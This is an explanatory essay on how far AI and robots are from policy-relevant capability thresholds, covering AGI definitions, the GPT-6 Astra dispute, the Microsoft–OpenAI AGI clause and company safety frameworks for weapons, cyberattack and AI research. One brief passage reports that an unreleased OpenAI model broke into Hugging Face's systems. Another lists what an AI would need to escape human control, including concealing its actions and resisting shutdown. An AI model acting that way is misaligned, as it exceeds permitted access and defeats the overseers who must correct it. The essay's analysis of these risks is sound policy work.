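# Judging how far AI and robots are from the capability levels that matter for policy

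## What is being compared, and why the size of the gap matters

A capability threshold is a stated level of artificial intelligence (AI) ability that should trigger action under a law or company policy, or by a government. The action might be tighter security around a system, a delayed release or a new legal duty. The gap is the distance between what current systems can do and a given threshold. Both terms apply to AI that works on a computer and AI that controls a robot, which have advanced at very different speeds.

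Thresholds of this kind already exist. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Such a framework typically consists of if-then commitments, in which the company names in advance a level of ability and the measure it will take if a system reaches that level. In the same year, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. They did so without having shown that the gap had closed.

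Governments can use thresholds too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose that officials decide in advance which developments should make them rethink their plans. One example is an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own. Once that happens, anyone whose plans assume slow progress should revise them.

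The size of the gap matters because it helps a government decide when to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that moves too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. If the gap is wide, there is more reason to wait, since later measures can draw on better knowledge of the systems, but if it is narrow, there is more reason to start now, because laws and inspectorates take time to build. The gap matters most for measures that waste effort if introduced too early and do no good if introduced too late. Other policies hardly depend on it. For example, Sarma and colleagues would keep investing in innovation whatever the forecast, and would base help for workers on observed changes in the job market.

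### Models, agents, benchmarks and robots

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. Today's models mostly learn their rules from data instead of having people write them by hand. The products people use contain more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

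An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools, without step-by-step instructions. An agent asked to repair a faulty program can read the files, change the code, run the tests and try again. The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and this working loop. The same model can do more in a better harness, so a tester who uses a poor one will overestimate the gap.

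A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a score on it measures performance on those questions under the test conditions. Thresholds usually concern something broader, such as the ability to do a scientist's work, so anyone who uses the score to judge whether a system has reached a threshold has to argue that it is evidence of that broader ability.

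A robot foundation model is trained on broad data to control robots, then adapted to particular tasks. Many current models take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and put out motor commands. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that the large majority of factory robots instead follow a script or a human operator's remote control. These robots may do useful work for years without adding much to the evidence on how well AI works in the physical world.

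### The 2016 argument that advanced AI was too far off for policy

People have long used the size of the gap to argue about what to do. In October 2016, for example, the Obama White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. The Council saw a "broad chasm" between the specialised systems of the day and "General AI", meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called its arrival within 20 years very unlikely. The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

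The Council had grounds for caution. It noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and that this took 40 years. It also warned against inferring broad ability from success at a single task. Much of the field agreed. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, reprints some of the public submissions. In one, the main professional society for AI research wrote that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. In another, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery put it decades away, if it came at all. Hibbard (2016) disagreed with the Council in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocking the comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing and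 suspecting that officials had played the matter down to avoid alarming the public.

Although the National Science and Technology Council thought the capabilities behind long-term fears were far away, it recommended that government keep a list of milestones, watch for them at home and abroad, and ask industry to give notice when one was near. It also argued that the right near-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not those fears were justified. If so, government can set near-term policy without measuring the gap. That view was reasonable when the options were research funding, in-house expertise and work on existing security and privacy risks. It is harder to defend now that companies have written down measures, such as safeguards against help with weapons, that they would have little reason to pay for if the relevant ability were remote.

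The answer also changed with the threshold, even within the same administration. In its follow-on report on automation and jobs, the White House called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans whom automation would disadvantage. It had not revised its view of general AI, but disrupting the job market requires much less than general AI. Machines only have to overtake people at more and more separate tasks, and the White House expected that to continue.

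### What the argument has to assume

The argument from distance is that no action is needed at present because the gap is large. It also assumes that somebody can measure the gap, and that the gap will close slowly enough to leave time to respond once people see it closing.

Some of the Council's own sources cast doubt on its conclusion. One footnote cites a review of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another says that expert estimates for the arrival of general AI range from 2030 to centuries away. The main text cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The covering letter called it very unlikely in a period ending only four years earlier, and it is difficult to see how both could be right.

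Ten years on, there are far more tests, but they have their own problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Tests often overstate what a system can do, for instance because the questions were in its training data. But it is also hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something, since performance depends on the exact prompt and examples. So a measured gap may be too narrow or too wide. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them or measure further progress.

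People rarely state the assumption about time openly, but Barack Obama did in a 2016 interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quotes. He saw some prudence in benchmarks that would show general intelligence on the horizon. If it came into view over three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". Let *T* be the time until systems reach the threshold and *L* the time a response takes, including the time to notice that one is needed. Waiting is safe only while *T* is greater than *L*. This must be true at the low end of the plausible range of *T* as well as for the best guess, because a government that discovers too late that *T* was short cannot get the time back.

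Estimates of *T* have not been stable. Sarma and colleagues report two large surveys, from 2022 and 2023, that asked AI researchers when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median answer moved from 2060 to 2047, so the expected time remaining fell from 38 years to 24 in one year. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies speak of one to four years. Sarma and colleagues argue that if the short estimates are right, an annual assessment would be too slow to inform decisions.

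None of this refutes the 2016 forecast. Its 20 years run until 2036, and the 2047 median is still "decades" away. Predictions that general AI would arrive soon also have a poor record. One review collected 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, and most put general AI within about 20 years. The weak point is the inference from the forecast to a policy of waiting. Even if the forecast is the best single guess, the range around it is wide, and part of that range leaves too little time.

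### Uneven capability

The gap is also hard to judge because AI does not approach human ability evenly. Researchers call its capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at something very hard for people and fail at something easy. Mathematics offers recent examples of success at hard tasks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem,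 on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Household robots are far from this. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots from the Californian company Figure completed 56% of their trials at tidying, folding towels and making beds in unfamiliar homes, according to the company. Most adults would expect to complete nearly all of them.

Part of the explanation is how the systems learn. Developers can improve a model at mathematics by rewarding answers that a program confirms are correct, and they can repeat this on a vast scale. There is no comparably easy way to check whether a robot has tidied a room. According to Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, the job is hard because objects lie anywhere, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape in the hand. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company,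 considers agility a smaller problem than transfer, the ability to perform in places, on objects or at tasks that the robot did not encounter in training.

The two abilities can advance separately. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including doing useful household work with robots and solving mathematical problems that require novel insight. By the end of November, the claim about mathematics was out of date. The claim about housework had weakened but still held, at least if a robot has to tidy the room successfully every time.

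A single "distance to human level" hides differences between capabilities. Suppose one system scores 95 out of 100 at research mathematics and 25 at housework, and another scores 60 at both. Each averages 60. The first system has already passed a threshold of 90 in mathematics, while the second is 30 points short. For a threshold of 50 in housework, the second has passed and the first is 25 points short. A government cannot tell from the average which system needs a response. A headline about one striking result has the same defect. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether the Riemann proof was the beginning of superintelligence, but a robot's difficulty with laundry that week would have been about as good a reason to conclude the opposite.

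The milestones of 2016 had this problem. Researchers told the National Science and Technology Council to look for three signs that general AI was approaching: a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning, one method that could do work that had previously required several, and systems that apply what they learn to new tasks. No such robot exists yet, but the other two signs have largely appeared, since one type of neural network, the transformer, now underlies most leading models, and a single model can translate between many languages and write poetry in them. An official waiting for the robot would have missed most of the progress since 2016.

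Even on a single task, a robot may have more than one gap to close. Epoch AI rates robots task by task on reliability, speed relative to a human, cost, and transfer to new surroundings, and a robot can be close to the level that matters on one of these and far from it on another. Which gap matters depends on the policy. For example, a labour ministry will care about cost, and a safety regulator more about how the robot fails.

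For this reason, the choice of threshold comes first in any assessment, because it determines which abilities count, which humans the system is compared with and how reliable the system has to be. Assessors then measure present systems on those abilities and check the measurements, since a weak harness or leaked test questions can shift a score a long way. Only a checked result is worth converting into a number and a date. The decision comes last, and whoever makes it needs to know the width of the range around the date as well as its middle.

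## Choosing a threshold: human-level intelligence

The threshold people mention most often is human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a stated range of tasks. To check whether a system has reached it, we need to know which tasks count, which people the system has to match and how closely. Organizations differ on these details.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in 2001.

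The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as the ability to do the work.

### Five kinds of definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is close to what a labour ministry wants to know, but it is hard to check. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that it may be impossible to measure a system's performance before companies have put it to work.

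"Most work" is also ambiguous. Suppose an economy has ten equally valuable jobs, each made up of ten equally valuable tasks, and a system does nine of the ten tasks in every job. The system does 90% of the work if we count tasks, but none of it if we count whole jobs.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed an employment test that measures progress by the fraction of the jobs people ordinarily do that machines can do acceptably. Many of these jobs are manual, so a full pass requires robots. OpenAI's charter does not specify whether "work" includes manual work. Fortune (2025) paraphrases the company's definition as covering "cognitive tasks", and on that reading a system could qualify without being able to do manual work.

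Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the yes-or-no question with a grid of performance and generality. Performance ranges from "no AI" through emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert system reaches the 90th percentile, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. A pocket calculator, an example from Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, and their general systems need only handle non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

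A government that adopted the grid would still have to pick a square on it and a list of tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality is a matter of degree and propose five levels of it instead of the grid's two. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical problem that the grid has no settled procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks. Those decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds systems that the grid would rate.

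Another approach is to score a range of mental abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten domains of cognition. The domains are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

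| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the latest score on Hendrycks and colleagues' website was still GPT-5's 57%. Ten of the 43 missing points were for storing new information over the long term, where GPT-5 scored zero. The researchers deliberately leave out physical skills and stress that the score does not directly predict automation.

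The scale also has a ceiling. The mathematics domain runs from arithmetic to calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks, so a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher on it. That is reasonable for a comparison with a well-educated adult, but an official who watched only this score would not notice that a system had gone far beyond any adult in one domain.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten faculties, though their list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would then report the percentage of people the system outperforms. Their list counts motor movements as one kind of output, but the framework is about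 cognition and includes no test of housework or manual labour. Nobody can yet produce results for all ten faculties, because good benchmarks are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. It need not match Einstein or have a body. Burnell and colleagues describe a profile close to this, in which a system scores above the human median on all ten faculties. That is a higher bar than "minimal" suggests. If people's abilities in the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but it must be well under half. A system could therefore be more capable than most people overall and still fall short because of one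 weak faculty.

Finally, some researchers define the threshold with a list of tasks. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry's claims, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, about ten tasks that AI might do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks, none of which requires a body, include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books. Such a list is concrete enough to bet on, but someone still has to judge whether a book is Pulitzer-calibre, and the list mixes things most adults can do with things hardly anyone can.

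### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era", but OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Huang had made a similar claim earlier, which people were already debating in March (Fortune, 2026). Marcus replied to the September post that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim. His post first mentioned the Nvidia systems that had trained Astra, then AGI, and then the 400,000 Nvidia chips still to come, according to the Chinese commentary *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (Huxiu, 2026).

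The AGI Society, a research association that has used the term since long before the present boom, tried to check the claim. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed.

Astra did extremely well on some benchmarks. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game worlds, it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. It also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

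Astra's results on practical computer work were mixed. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra left much of the work undone, but these scores can't be called failures because the benchmarks have no pass mark for AGI.

Other tests had no Astra result. The Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a human, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot account for. Everything the Society lists as tested on Astra itself is computer work, which leaves out the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Society also declines to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes solution, because a stronger internal OpenAI model found it and Astra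 only helped to formalise and verify it. Combining the achievements of several systems does not satisfy a definition that requires breadth in one.

Whether Astra is AGI therefore depends more on the definition than on any of these scores. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" in 2023, so by the lowest general level of their grid, AGI arrived years before Astra. Astra probably reaches "competent" on many tasks, but nobody has specified which tasks it must perform at that level to count as a competent general system.

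OpenAI's definition is harder to meet, and there is little evidence that Astra meets it. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for the model on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of work tasks from a range of occupations. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the later version GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the organisation's standard for an employee. Results from one employer can't show what is true of most work, but they are evidence against the claim that Astra meets OpenAI's definition. A model that only operates a computer falls well short of Nilsson's test, which includes manual jobs.

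Nobody appears to have scored Astra on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Astra loses what it learns during a session when the session ends. If so, Astra would still score little or nothing for long-term memory storage, and could not get much above 90% even with full marks everywhere else.

Marcus wrote after the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks, in a post reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*. That now looks too severe. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof bears directly on the task of making proofs checkable, and its ARC-AGI-3 result bears on the task of learning new games. Even if judges accepted both, Astra would still be six tasks short.

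Forrester, a consultancy, calls Astra AGI. To its credit, it wrote down its criteria a year earlier, but they require the first stage of AGI to be effective only "within a specific domain and under close supervision". This standard omits the breadth that most other definitions require and the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires.

Some of the disagreement is about how a system learns rather than how well it performs. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who thinks AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because from then on people could ask them to do almost anything. Joscha Bach, another researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet to learn. The two could agree on every Astra score and still disagree about AGI, because Bach cares how a system acquires its abilities. Burnell and colleagues deliberately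 count only what a system can accomplish. For most policy purposes they are right, since losing a job to a machine harms a worker just as much if the machine learned inefficiently.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people trying to build it. The best-documented case is Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for years the agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its versions.

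OpenAI's public definition, in its charter, gave the parties no way to tell when it had been met. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added the condition that OpenAI's systems be capable of generating about $100 billion in total profits for early investors. Profit is easier to check than performance at "most economically valuable work". But it also depends on prices, costs and competitors, so a company might earn $100 billion from a system far below human level, or lose money on one far above it.

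OpenAI and Microsoft also had to settle who would decide whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI alone could declare it, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Under the terms described in OpenAI (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not define AGI or explain how the companies would choose the experts. An independent panel removes the conflict of interest, but its members still need criteria for judging whether AGI has been reached.

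In February 2026 a joint statement from OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later the companies replaced both with dates. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced the same terms on 27 April. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither announcement mentions AGI, but Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and it is hard to read it any other way.

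This does not prove that an AGI trigger is unworkable. The companies may have dropped the clause in exchange for other changes in the same deal, which also covered OpenAI's freedom to sell through rival cloud providers. Still, Microsoft cited "greater predictability" as a benefit, and the timing was fortunate. If the October terms had still applied in September, an official declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have sent the argument over Astra to the panel, with revenue and research rights at stake.

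Two companies with many lawyers and strong financial reasons to be exact spent years on this trigger and eventually settled on a date. A date is a fair way to divide revenue, but a government cannot always use one, because a safety measure has to be in place when the dangerous ability arrives.

A narrower trigger is easier to use only if someone defines it in advance. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025 and later set a more specific goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. But The Decoder reports that he and OpenAI's chief scientist planned to "define what that means" when the time came.

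### Dangerous abilities can arrive before human level

Even a precise definition of human level may be the wrong threshold for safety, because a system can be dangerous before it meets the definition. For example, a model could help someone make a biological weapon even if it cannot follow a film. A weakness is reassuring only if the harm requires the missing ability. Developers were already adding safeguards against help with biological weapons in 2025, when GPT-5 scored only 57% on that definition.

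Machines also do not need every skill that people bring to a task. Chess programs overtook the best players by searching far more positions, while grandmasters probably still judged any single position better. An assessor who waited for programs to match human judgement would have missed when they started winning.

Huxiu adds that people can come to depend on AI before it passes any recognised test. A bank that redesigns its procedures around AI and lets its staff lose their old skills may be unable to go back to working without it, even if the system meets none of the definitions above.

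Defenders of a human-level threshold can reply that breadth matters in its own right, and for labour they have a point. Workers who lose one kind of job to a machine can move to another only while there are things that machines do worse or at greater cost, and the broader the system, the fewer such jobs remain. But the effects on the labour market would begin before AI reached human level. In the ten-job economy described above, the system cannot do a single whole job, but it leaves people only a tenth of the original work, which employers would probably combine into fewer jobs.

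Breadth also matters for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. To stay out of control, a system would have to plan over long periods, conceal its actions, obtain money and computing power, and respond to people trying to stop it. A serious weakness in any of these abilities would give people a chance to intervene. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in even one of their ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

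That is a reason to measure breadth, but gaps in a model's abilities are less reassuring than they seem. Better software can make up for some of them. Astra, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Several systems working together can also make up for one another's weaknesses. A regulator who relied on a model's poor memory would have to check that nobody could supply the memory from outside.

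A system that matched well-educated adults across all cognitive work would very likely have crossed many narrower danger thresholds already, so meeting this broad definition would be a strong reason to act if nobody had acted yet. But a regulator can infer little about any particular danger from a system's failure to meet it. A labour ministry has good reason to track human-level AI, provided it states whether it is counting tasks or whole jobs and whether it includes manual work. An agency guarding against biological weapons or cyberattacks needs a threshold for the specific ability it is worried about.

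## Choosing a threshold: specific dangers and legal triggers

A threshold can also name a single danger. GPT-6 Astra reached one of these before its launch set off the argument about AGI, and OpenAI did not need a view on AGI to respond. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack in its safety framework, meaning that it could not show with stated confidence that the model was below that level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, further tests had persuaded the company that Astra was at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later with extra monitoring and limited access to the strongest cyber abilities.

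### The companies' thresholds compared

The table gives the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Google wording dates from September 2025 and comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the three companies. In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its 2025 announcement to add "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

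| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training; a higher level covers novel weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Critical: helps an expert create a novel threat, or works without people | Helps "low to medium resourced actors", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
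| Cyberattack | None | High: removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: attacks well-protected systems without human guidance | Helps with high-impact attacks, adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers, or "double the rate of progress" | High: like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research | AI progress "substantially accelerating" |

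The companies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold, but words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to judgement. They can be made more concrete by measuring uplift, which is how much better or faster people do something with AI than without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes giving novices a simulated task with and without a model and comparing their success rates. Anthropic decided in advance that a twofold improvement in its own uplift trials would be a warning signal. Anterola and colleagues report a 1.82-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.97-fold improvement with Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.5 was above or below the threshold.

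The higher biological threshold was originally worded too loosely. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, the threshold described significant help that "many models already" gave. Anthropic said this was not the risk it had in mind, and it revised the threshold in May (change log in Anthropic (2026)). The current version applies to a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons. It also specifies the user (a well-resourced team), the experts whose skills the model would replace (perhaps a few hundred leading specialists) and the baseline for comparison (a world with only the best AI models of 2023).

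The fixed date is useful because if testers compared each model only with the previous one, every step could look small while the total change became very large. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline for biology, the tools available in 2021.

The companies and the law set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California and New York law define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would exceed the states' death threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI has other safety measures for lesser harms.

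For AI research, Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are closer than their wordings suggest. Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, a gain of twelve months. One way to meet OpenAI's Critical level is for a model to produce new generations of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. If "several" means three, that is fifteen months of progress in three, also a gain of twelve months. OpenAI's version requires this gain in a quarter of the time, so reaching it takes a more capable system. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose OpenAI's version as a minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted. Anthropic's version is also easier to meet because it counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, and in November Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected.

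Naming a threshold does not settle what a company will do when it reaches it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one company paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

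OpenAI's framework is stricter on paper. At the Critical level, the company is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, the halt was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. OpenAI paused partly because a different unreleased model of its own had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, after Astra's release, OpenAI was still preparing a framework to codify the new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, so outsiders could read what the company had done but had little to compare it with.

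### What a model can do and how much harm it adds

OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do. Google DeepMind's concern how much harm a model is likely to add, which also depends on who gets to use it. To translate between the two, Anterola and colleagues estimate for each kind of attack

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm when one does. They subtract the same product for a world without AI and add up the results for all kinds of attack. Then they multiply by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public service and lower if the developer vets its users. It can be higher than 1 if the developer lets anyone download the model, because users can then strip out its safeguards.

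Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cybercrime if the public had access to it. If the threshold for expected harm were $1 billion a year, the model would be far above it. If vetting reduced exposure to 1% of the public level, the expected harm would fall to $0.68 billion, below the threshold, even though the model's capabilities would be unchanged. The model meets OpenAI's High threshold in both cases.

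The $68 billion figure is very rough. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, and the result scales with an estimate of the present annual cost of cybercrime, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the top of that range, 1% exposure gives $1.36 billion, which puts the model over the threshold again. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from everyday crime such as email fraud. Defenders also use AI against this kind of crime, but the calculation leaves out that defense. The researchers defend a more modest conclusion, that public access would exceed $1 billion at any point in the range.

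They give no figure for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. They also found no test that covers the whole process, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has been validated by more than one group.

Expected harm is closer to what a government cares about, but a developer that wants to release a model can more easily convince itself that the model is below an expected-harm threshold, for example by assuming that its vetting works. A capability threshold is the better trigger for starting to protect a model, because developers can test for the capability before deciding who will have access. Expected harm is more useful afterwards, when they choose between a public and a restricted release.

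### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it finished Mythos Preview. In an earlier version of its policy, it had written that help with sophisticated cyberattacks "could pose serious risks" but that the exact threshold was unclear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, and did not restore it in the July 2026 version.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anterola and colleagues report that it completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, failed all ten of its attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, succeeded twice. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High and was substantially ahead of GPT-5.5. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second needs more than ten attempts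 per model, since a gap of six to two could easily be luck.

Anthropic restricted the model anyway, giving access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). OpenAI had classed GPT-5.5 as High and released it with new safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Anterola and colleagues treat the episode as a contrast between OpenAI, which had a working threshold, and Anthropic, which did not. But Anthropic was more restrictive, at least at first. It lacked a rule that outsiders could have read beforehand and that would bind it the next time, when a restriction might cost it more.

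Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The difference should matter to governments because it affects which response would work. A model that is mainly good at exploiting known flaws endangers organisations that are slow to install updates, so pressing them to update faster would help. Faster updates would not be enough protection against a model that also finds new flaws.

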